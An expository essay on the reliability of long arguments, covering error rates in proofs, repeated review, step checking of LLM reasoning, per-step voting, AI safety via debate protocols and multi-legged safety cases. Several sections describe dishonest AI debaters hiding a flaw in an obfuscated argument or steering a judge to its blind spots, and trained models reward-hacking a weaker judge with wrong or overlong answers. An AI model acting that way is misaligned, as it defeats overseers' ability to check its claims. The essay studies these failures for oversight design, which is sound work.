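Avigad supports this account with examples from mathematical practice and gives no measured error rates, so it explains how informal proofs can be reliable but not how reliable they are. Hamami's *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) discusses a related challenge, that a proof checked by fallible people may be no more reliable than a good method that isn't deductive. De Millo and colleagues describe one such method, Michael Rabin's test of whether a large number is prime, which has an extremely small probability of error. It is hard to see why one person's reading of a 400-step proof should deserve more confidence than that test. In engineering, too, a good measurement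 can deserve more confidence than a long calculation.

### A wrong step and a wrong conclusion

The 36.6% figure is the probability that no step is wrong. The conclusion may still hold if a step is wrong. Avigad notes that mathematicians still credit a paper with proving a theorem when one of its lemmas is misstated, provided the repair is minor. *Epistemic Value of Proof* goes further and argues that a proof can have epistemic value even if nobody could formalise it.

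Suppose that each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of containing an error, and that only one error in ten is beyond repair. The chance that the chain contains no irreparable error is then 90.5%. This equals the chance that it would contain no errors at all if each step had only a 0.1% chance of an error.

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, suggest that the serious errors in a proof are likely to be at bottlenecks, which are claims that join two groups of closely connected claims. An error deep inside a group is often easy to repair, because the surrounding claims limit what the correct claim could be, but an error at a bottleneck may force mathematicians to revise the whole proof. In the tank model, a single estimate of how fast the relief valve can release pressure might be a bottleneck, if every later calculation uses it.

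Assessors should be careful about discounting errors that someone could repair. The one-in-ten figure applies to accidental errors, which may fall anywhere. An untrusted AI that is trying to mislead needs only one error, and will put it where it matters. Even an honest mistake leaves the argument unsound until somebody repairs it, so a cautious assessor gives an untrusted author no credit for possible repairs.

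### Networks of claims

Viteri and DeDeo also offer an explanation of how readers become certain of long proofs. They represent a proof as a network in which each claim is linked to the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. A simulated reader considers one claim at a time and tends to bring it into line with its neighbours. Belief can therefore travel forwards, from premises to conclusions, and backwards, from a plausible conclusion to the premises that would explain it. The backward kind of reasoning is called abduction. A number β sets the strength of the links and corresponds to an error rate per link of

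ε = 1 / (1 + e²ᵝ),

where e is here the base of natural logarithms.

Viteri and DeDeo applied the model to 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq and to five human texts, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The simulated reader started with a mild bias towards believing each claim. With an error rate of 1% per link, the reader's belief in the final theorem exceeded 99% for most of the proofs, which was higher than its confidence in any single inference. For the four-colour theorem, with 12,407 claims in the network, belief was 98.9%, whereas multiplying 99% by itself that many times gives practically zero.

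As the error rate falls, belief jumps from uncertainty to near certainty. The influence of one claim on another fades along any single path, but in these networks the number of paths grows with distance and can make up for the fading. Simple chains and ordinary trees have too few paths for the jump to happen, and that includes an argument tree in which each subclaim supports only one claim. The tank engineers could add links by using their model to predict other things, such as last month's temperature readings. A correct prediction would support many steps at once.

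However, the model describes how people come to believe a proof, not how often they are right. In the model, believing one premise can raise a reader's confidence in the conclusion even when the reader rejects another premise that the conclusion needs. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that people could come to believe a theorem with a faulty proof in the same way, and that testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs for comparison. A clever author could also write a false argument full of cross-references. High confidence in an argument is justified only if the links between its steps would probably have exposed an error.

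The model also predicts that too much trust in one direction of reasoning can lower confidence. If a reader relies almost entirely on intuition about the conclusion, one moment of doubt about it will lead them to reject a good proof as "too crazy to be true".

Separate lines of reasoning raise the probability of being right, as well as the feeling of certainty, if either line would be enough on its own. An earlier version of the paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), compares one chain of 2k steps with two independent chains of k steps. If each step has an error rate of ε, the probability of failure drops from 1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ to (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)². For 100 steps in total, an error rate of 0.1% gives a drop from 9.5% to 0.24%. An error rate of 1% gives a drop from 63.4% to 15.6%, which is still high because each chain of 50 steps is quite likely to fail.

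### What repeated review can achieve

Most engineering arguments have only one line of reasoning, so engineers review it several times. Suppose each step has a probability e of containing an error, each reviewer catches a share s of the errors, and the author corrects whatever they find. After k reviewers, the probability that a given step is still wrong is

e(1 − s)ᵏ.

With e = 1%, s = 70% and two reviewers, this is 0.01 × 0.3², or 0.09%. Confidence in a chain of 100 steps rises from 36.6% to about 91%.

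The formula assumes that corrections introduce no new errors and that an error missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the next to find. The second assumption is rarely true, because reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. For example, if their textbook ignores heating by the sun, they may all accept a tank model that ignores it.

Suppose that a share b of errors is invisible to every reviewer, and that reviewers catch 70% of the rest. The probability that a step is still wrong is then

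e[b + (1 − b)(1 − s)ᵏ].

| Reviewers | Confidence in 100 steps, all errors visible | Confidence in 100 steps, 20% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 81.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 81.9% |

The third reviewer adds about 4 points when some errors are invisible, and all further reviewers together add less than 2. By then, the engineers would do better to use a different kind of check, such as a measurement or a review by someone from another field.

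A company could easily miss this problem. Suppose it finds that one reviewer catches 70% of all errors, visible and invisible. Each reviewer must then catch 87.5% of the visible errors. The simple formula gives 91% confidence after two reviews, but the correct figure is 81%. Planting known errors would not reveal the invisible share either, because whoever plants an error can see it.

The limit of about 82% depends on the invisible errors being independent from step to step, but they may share a cause. If one misconception caused all of them, they would occur together, and confidence with unlimited review could be as high as 99.8%. If no two ever occurred together, it would be 80%. In either case, adding reviewers who miss the same errors would not raise confidence.

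Repeated review also takes a lot of work, since every reviewer has to read every step. Debate is meant to avoid this by having the judge decide only a small disputed part.

### How errors spread in AI reasoning

Language models often reason in written steps, and researchers can insert an error into such a chain to test whether a checking method detects its effects. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from algebra. A model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, then makes a mistake while simplifying the equation and gets 5x = 9x − 20. From this it correctly derives x = 5. A checker that reads the whole chain may approve this last step because it follows from the line before, but the result is unsupported because it depends on the earlier errors.

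You et al. designed a method called ARES to avoid this. It treats the given facts as premises and examines the derived claims in order. For each claim, a language model estimates the probability that it follows from the premises accepted so far. ARES then adds the claim to the premises with that probability, so a claim rated 80% is added in about 80% of runs. A claim's score is the average of these estimates over many runs. A claim that depends on an unsupported step gets a low score, because that step is usually missing from the premises.

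You et al. tested ARES on artificial chains that were each missing a necessary rule. They scored each method by macro-F1, which counts both missed errors and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect checker. With GPT-4o-mini estimating the probabilities, ARES scored 90.3%. The best alternative, asking the same model to judge the whole chain at once, scored 62.8%. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES scored at least 89%, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

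On more natural reasoning, this advantage almost disappeared. ARES scored 64.0% on one set of mathematical chains, against 64.3% for judging the whole chain, and 70.8% on another set, against 69.9% for checking each claim against everything before it. You et al. explain that errors spread less in these chains and that human labellers did not always mark inherited errors. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 49.8% on the second set, while a method that used only the original facts scored 57.9%. These scores are out of date because much stronger models are now available, but ARES would still depend on how well the model judges a single inference.

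ARES has a statistical guarantee, but it limits only the error from sampling. For ten derived claims, 265 runs are enough for a 90% chance that every estimated score is within 0.1 of the score that unlimited runs would give. If the language model wrongly classifies a step as valid, more runs will only estimate the wrong score more precisely. The method suits arguments that someone has already split into steps, where the starting facts are reliable and the model can identify what follows from them.

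Reviewers of the tank argument could borrow the idea by asking whether each step follows from its premises and whether those premises have support. They should also count an inherited error only once when they add up doubts. If a wrong wall thickness spoils thirty later calculations, there is one error to correct, though all thirty calculations need redoing.

### Voting at every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected errors before they could spread. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier experiments, language models had gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

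The MAKER system uses a separate call to a language model for each move and provides only the information needed for that move. It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It throws out answers with suspicious features, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly. MAKER completed the whole task without error, using relatively small models.

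The mathematics explains why a small lead is enough. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 99% and k is 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, and the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is 34%. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to 98.9%. Increasing the required lead by another vote would allow a task about a hundred times as long with the same chance of success.

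Voting requires that, at every step, no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. If the chance of a right answer at some step is 40%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces it to 16%. A model that is right 99% of the time can still fail this condition, because it may be wrong almost every time on the remaining 1% of steps. No reviewer sees these errors, and a larger vote makes them more certain to win. Meyerson and colleagues also take the division into steps as given, and each step in the puzzle is a small, well-defined move with an answer that is easy to compare with others.

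Some of the 100 steps behind the tank model, such as converting units or copying the wall thickness from a drawing, are like this. Deciding which physical effects to include is different, because most engineers, or most language models, may leave out the same one. If voting made 90 of the steps practically certain and the other ten stayed at 99%, confidence in the chain would rise from 36.6% to 90.4%, and almost all the remaining doubt would come from those ten judgements.

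## How reliable is a subclaim that has been settled by debate?

Engineers who vote on which physical effects to include in the tank model may all leave out the same one. In a debate, an opponent who knows about the missing effect has a reason to point it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI.

In recursive debate, the defender divides a claim into subclaims and the attacker picks one for the next round. This repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide. If the divisions are sound, every false claim has at least one false subclaim. So if the original claim is false, an attacker that always picks a false subclaim will end with a small claim that the judge can see is false.

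*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has made a large change to a program. The attacker says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the attacker disputes a step that calls a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

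### Random mistakes and blind spots

Suppose each claim has ten subclaims and the tree has three levels, so it ends in 1,000 small claims. A judge who checks them all, with an independent 1% chance of a mistake on each, has about a 0.004% chance of making no mistakes. In a debate, the judge decides only one of the 1,000. If the honest debater always makes the best choice, the verdict is wrong 1% of the time.

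That figure assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, like unpredictable lapses of attention. A judge may instead have blind spots, questions they reliably get wrong, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards them. If the tank model is good but the judge would wrongly reject ten of the 1,000 small claims, a dishonest attacker needs to find only one of the ten. A dishonest defender can divide a false claim so that the error falls in a small claim that the judge wrongly accepts. If each of the 1,000 claims has an independent 1% chance of being a blind spot, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one is. Against an opponent who knows the judge well enough to find it, debate is then as doubtful as relying on the judge to be right about all 1,000 claims.

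*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis from the same year, which similarly finds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest defender can also win in front of a perfect judge, because the attacker has to find the false subclaim. That may be much harder than knowing that one exists.

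Take a 600-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. The defender claims that the number is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, because the smaller factor is below the square root. Both debaters know this, but the attacker can only guess which range to dispute. The defender then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. The judge finally checks a narrow range that almost certainly contains no factor, and the defender wins.

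This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments, so AI debaters may well learn to use such arguments in training. A dishonest defender of the tank model could base its argument on hundreds of plausible approximations, one of them badly wrong, with neither AI able to tell which. When an attacker fails to refute a long argument, this may show only that any flaws in it are hard to find.

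### Writing out the whole argument

Researchers have designed several debate protocols, or sets of rules, to deal with this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, which gives up recursion. The defender writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check, the attacker points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest attacker can find any mistake by going through the steps in turn and predicting what a person would say about each.

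The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. However, the AI debaters still have to write and read every step, and people must be able to check the full argument given enough time. The debaters also have to predict human answers very accurately.

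People can answer the same question differently, so one version of the protocol allows for uncertain answers. For each judgement, the defender states how likely a person is to say yes. In one example, the defender is an AI reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If the attacker objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

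Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on a number K such that changing each answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. K plays much the same role as the number of parts in the sum of doubts. The number of human judgements grows with K², and K can be as large as the number of steps, so the protocol saves the judge work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

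The theorem describes how the work required grows, but it does not offer a practical procedure. With the constants in the 2023 paper, even K = 1 requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. An honest debater is then guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning a single debate. Holding about 130 debates and taking the majority verdict would raise this to 99%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a slightly different version of this theorem in Lean, so there is little doubt that the guarantee follows from its assumptions. One assumption is that the truth about each step is whatever people would say about it, so if most people share a blind spot, their mistake counts as the correct answer. The paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

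### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, brings back recursion but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. The defender divides a claim into subclaims, and its opponent estimates how likely each is to be true. The defender then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human answer shows how far off the estimate was, and the defender earns a reward proportional to the error if it named the right direction. It can also earn smaller rewards in earlier rounds by exposing inconsistencies between the opponent's estimates.

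In the debate about the 600-digit number, the opponent can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely to be that range. Each subclaim then has a probability of 90%, but the probability that all ten are true is zero. This is the lottery paradox with ten tickets. To earn a large reward, the defender would have to choose the range with the factor, but it doesn't know which one to choose. It will probably choose a range without a factor, where the estimate of 90% is only 10 points too low. If the defender uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

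An honest defender can always win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its division of the claim into subclaims is stable. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever the doubt about each subclaim is at most ε, the doubt about the claim above is at most ρε, however the doubts are related. For a conjunction of q subclaims, the doubts add up to at most qε, so ρ equals q. The defender of a true claim may lose if the claim has only unstable divisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such a claim from a false one with an obfuscated argument.

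Against a dishonest defender, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a false claim may still win on a particular one. The opponent's workload also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten, so each claim can have only a few subclaims. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that a trained defender will answer more than 95% of questions correctly only if the defender has a stable division for all but one question in 25,600 and knows the answers equally often.

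The original version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each subclaim. The mistake was in a definition, as with the formal specifications discussed earlier. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the paper's July 2026 version corrects it.

### Rejecting divisions that are too sensitive

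*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The defender divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The attacker calculates the sensitivity of this division, which measures how easily a few false subclaims could overturn the claim. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the attacker picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it has calculated, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The attacker needs to understand how the subclaims support the claim but doesn't need to know which of them are false.

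Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it, and the defender says that 66 are. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An attacker that picks one of the 66 at random has a chance of at least 17/66, or just over a quarter, of picking one of these. The same holds for any number of papers. If the defender says that two thirds support the claim when at most half do, it is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, and

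(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a mistake about one of them is enough to overturn the majority. The attacker's chance may then be as low as 1 in 50.

For other kinds of division, the attacker gives each subclaim a weight. If the defender being wrong about every subclaim in a set would overturn the claim, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The attacker chooses weights that meet this condition with the smallest possible total over all subclaims. That total is the sensitivity ρ, known in mathematics as fractional block sensitivity. The attacker then picks one subclaim, each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the claim is false, the subclaims the defender is wrong about form such a set, so the attacker picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers would overturn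 the majority, so each has a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

One false subclaim is enough to overturn a conjunction. Each of the q subclaims must therefore have a weight of at least 1, so the sensitivity is q, the highest possible for a division into q parts. An attacker that picks a subclaim at random has a 1/q chance of finding the flaw. The deductive steps in the tank argument are all conjunctions, so this attacker has the lowest possible chance of finding a flaw in them.

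Over d levels, the attacker reaches a false claim at the bottom with a probability of at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so 191 debates give a 95% chance of catching a dishonest defender at least once, even in a tree with 99³, or nearly a million, claims at the bottom. With three levels of conjunctions of ten subclaims each, the probability is 1/1,000, and the same 95% chance takes 2,995 debates. By then, the judge will have decided about 950 of the 1,000 claims at the bottom, so the debates save almost no work.

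Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. A checker that is right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, must ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions. For 95% reliability and conjunctions of ten at three levels, that is 900 questions. A checker that asks fewer will seldom look at some set of claims that could decide the outcome, and the error may be there.

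This lower bound counts the attacker's inquiries as well as the judge's, so it also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks one step but the attacker has to examine them all. The bound assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different and can be checked only by asking for a human judgement.

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate's holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. But this protocol, like the other two, treats the judge's answers as correct.

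### What proof changes

A subclaim with a machine-checked proof doesn't need a human judge, so the lower bound does not cover it. Li and colleagues' protocol treats every subclaim as a matter of judgement, but their reasoning extends easily to arguments that mix proof and judgement.

Suppose a claim is a conjunction of q subclaims and the defender has proved all but k of them. If the claim is false, at least one of the k unproved subclaims is false. The attacker can ignore the others and pick at random among the k, with a chance of at least 1/k of finding a false one. In terms of weights, the proved subclaims can have a weight of zero, so the sensitivity falls from q to k. If k subclaims are unproved at each of d levels, the attacker reaches a false claim at the bottom with a probability of at least

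k^(−d).

For ten subclaims at each of three levels, the figures are:

| Unproved subclaims out of ten | Unproved claims at the bottom | Minimum chance that one debate reaches a false claim | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 125 | 1/125 | 373 |
| 3 | 27 | 1/27 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 1/8 | 23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Proving eight of the ten subclaims at each level makes a single debate 125 times as likely to find the flaw. Only eight unproved claims then remain at the bottom, so the judge could decide all of them instead of relying on random selection.

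Suppose the assessors think there is an 8% chance that the tank model is wrong, the judge makes no mistakes, and an honest defender always wins. If the defender survives one debate that had a 1/1,000 chance of exposing a flaw if there is one, the chance that the model is wrong falls only to 7.99%. If the debate had a 1/8 chance of exposing a flaw, it falls to 7.1%, and after the defender survives 23 such debates, it is about 0.4%.

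Repeating a debate also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, because the judge answers a new question each time the attacker reaches a different claim. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong and one wrong answer is enough to defeat an honest defender, eight different questions add at most 8 percentage points to the defender's chance of losing. With 950 questions, the defender is almost certain to lose. Proof reduces the number of questions the judge must answer, so it protects true claims as well as helping to expose false ones.

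These gains depend on each proof matching its subclaim. If the formal statement is weaker than the subclaim, the subclaim may be false despite the proof. In that case the proof is worse than no proof, because an attacker that picks only among unproved subclaims will never pick the false one, whereas without the proof it would have had a chance of at least 1/q of picking it at that level.

The engineers can allow for this by adding the claim that the formal statement matches the subclaim, and letting the attacker dispute it. But if each of eight proofs has its own matching claim, the attacker again has ten claims to dispute, and the sensitivity falls only if one matching claim covers several proofs. If all eight proofs at each step share a single specification, three claims remain open to dispute and the chance over three levels is 1/27.

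Alternatively, reviewers could check every match before the debate begins. If each step has eight proofs and leaves two subclaims to divide further, the three levels contain seven steps and 56 proofs. A doubt of even 0.5% about each match adds up to 28%.

The tank argument shows the same effect. The proof in version two leaves four parts open to dispute, the same number as in version one, so it does not make the top step less sensitive.

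### Debates before human judges

Experiments can measure how often real judges get the answer right. Carro and colleagues tested debate on 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. One topic was supersonic aircraft, which some people think never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges had no expertise in the subject, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

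Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer, which might be right or wrong, did not improve accuracy (51% before and 49% after). When the researchers combined the separate verdicts of a group's members and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not help.

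Judges' confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% were that confident. The study collected 507 human judgements across all its conditions. Engineers judging a tank would know more about their subject than these participants did, and few would start with a mistaken belief. But the study's debaters had not been trained to win, and an AI that had been might be better at misleading a judge.

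Style can affect the verdict too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 human judges. Persuasive techniques such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Debates before AI judges

Human judgements are expensive, so developers would like a weaker AI to judge debates between stronger ones. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Voting did not significantly help the AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

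*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge's macro-F1 score was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when the judge heard only the AI that proposed the answer, and judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

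Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing. The judge could see the whole problem from the start, so the result might be different for debates that narrow the question at every round.

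Training makes the judge's task harder, because the debaters learn what persuades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. A model trained against the known correct answers reached 77.3%.

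These results depended on a 150-word limit on each critique. In early trials without a limit, the critiques became longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. This preference is a blind spot of the kind described above, and the critic found it through training alone. The limit removed the problem but also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

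### Judging research proposals

Some subclaims are matters of expert opinion, such as whether a test programme is likely to reveal the faults that matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI can make a similar kind of judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

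In August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most other models scored close to 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimated it by giving each proposal a score from a randomly chosen researcher outside the original pair and checking whether the same proposal came out ahead. Agreement was 83% in the cases where one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these among the 92 pairs. A reader of *TASTE*, commenting on the forum LessWrong, calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and suggested that both people and models could do better with more time.

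Both human figures cover only the easier cases, because the benchmark includes only pairs where the researchers felt strongly and their scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before discussion and without this selection, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. They may also agree and be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. A debate that ends on a question like these will have the same uncertainty, although TASTE itself does not involve a debate.

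Suppose the assessors are 92% confident in the tank model and a debate ends in the defender's favour. Suppose also that the debate always reaches a false claim if there is one, and that the judge is equally accurate on true and false claims. Confidence in the model then rises to 94.5% if the judge is right 60% of the time, to 97.5% if the judge is right 77% of the time, and to 99.9% if the judge is right 99% of the time. Judges are more likely to reach 99% accuracy on a question such as which version of a library is installed than on which of two research plans is better. A debate about the tank model should therefore continue until it reaches something the judge can look up or measure.

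## What is gained when proof and judgement support the same claim?

Version two of the tank argument drops the reviewers' verdict on the code once a proof is available. The engineers could instead keep both, so that a proof and informal evidence support the same claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes a British defence standard that suggests this, with one argument based on logical proof and another on statistical testing.

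A second line of evidence is useful because more evidence of the same kind soon stops helping. In one example, a protection system is tested on 4,603 demands (occasions when it has to act) and never fails. This gives 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, provided that the tests represent real use. If there is a 1% doubt about that assumption, the total doubt may be almost 2%. Ten times as many tests would remove nearly all of the 1% doubt left by the test results, but none of the doubt about the assumption. A proof doesn't depend on the choice of tests, although it does depend on the specification.

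### Multiplying the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which is code that should never run but might if a fault activated it. Assessors are 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. If either method is enough and the two fail independently, the doubts multiply:

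doubt about the claim = doubt₁ × doubt₂ × … × doubtₙ.

Here the result is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

The calculation needs a side claim that the two methods are independent and adequate. If the assessors are 90% confident in that claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply again by 90% and get about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and the drop makes sense only for some kinds of doubt. If both methods checked for the wrong thing, neither supports the main claim, and the 95% was already too high. But if the doubt is only about independence, adding static analysis cannot reduce confidence below 95%.

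When nothing is known about how the failures are related, confidence that at least one line is right lies in the range

max(c₁, c₂) ≤ P(at least one right) ≤ min(1, c₁ + c₂).

With 95% confidence in one line of support and 90% in the other, combined confidence in the claim is between 95% and 100%. The range is much wider when both lines are weak. With 49% confidence in each, it runs from 49% to 98%. Multiplying the two doubts gives a combined doubt of about 26%, or 74% confidence.

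The product of doubts can also count the same confidence twice. Suppose the assessors were 90% confident before they saw any evidence and still 90% confident after the static analysis. The analysis added no support for the claim, yet the rule still raises 95% to 99.5%. Bayes' theorem counts the starting confidence only once, so the combined confidence stays at 95% if the two results are independent given whether the claim is true. Had the assessors started at 50%, the same two figures would combine to 99.4%, and the product of doubts would be almost right.

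### A network for testing and verification

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a six-variable Bayesian network to work out how much a second line of argument adds to confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

| Variable | What directly affects it |
|---|---|
| Whether the specification is correct | – |
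| Whether the test oracle is correct | The specification |
| The system's true probability of failure on a demand | The specification |
| Whether verification succeeds | The specification and the true failure probability |
| Whether the tests show any failures | The oracle and the true failure probability |
| Whether the assessors accept the claim | The verification and test results |

Because the oracle is linked to the specification, one mistake can undermine both lines of argument. If the tank's specification sets the pressure limit too high, and somebody uses that limit to decide which test results count as passes, a dangerous program will be proved to meet the specification and will also pass the tests.

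Littlewood and Wright study the ideal case, in which verification succeeds and the tests show no failures. They pessimistically assume that verification against a wrong specification always succeeds and that tests judged by a wrong oracle always pass.

In one calculation, there is a 20% doubt about the specification and the system passes 4,602 tests. The final doubt about the claim is 0.02% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong in those cases. The overall doubt about the oracle can be 20% either way, so the more than 400-fold difference is due entirely to whether the two mistakes coincide.

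The next table shows the doubt that remains in less extreme cases. The figures in the last row are recalculated from the model's formulas.

| Prior doubts about specification and oracle | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20%, with a 10% chance that both are wrong | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 35% and 50%, with a 10% chance that both are wrong | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 35% and 50%, with a 25% chance that both are wrong | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

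The middle row is the example Littlewood and Wright use to show that a second line can cut doubt to about a third. They call it reasonably plausible and say the two mistakes tend to occur together, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they list give −0.075. Those probabilities make the oracle 71% likely to be correct if the specification is wrong and only 38% likely if the specification is right, which is hard to believe. The last row changes the covariance to 0.075 and keeps the other assumptions, and the second line then removes only about a quarter of the doubt. Multiplying the separate doubts would have given less than 2% in every row.

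### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can make a claim less credible. In one example, an assessor is 99.6% confident in the claim before any testing. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and confidence falls to 66.8%.

The assessor had expected the system to meet its target but not to be perfect, which implied that a correct oracle would report about seven failures. The absence of failures suggests that the oracle is missing them, so doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Doubt about the specification also rises, to 33%, because a wrong oracle often goes with a wrong specification. A program built to a wrong specification probably fails too often, so confidence in the claim falls.

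A second line of support can lower confidence even if it would raise it on its own. In another example, the assessor starts with 80.0% confidence. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests lowers it by more than three percentage points.

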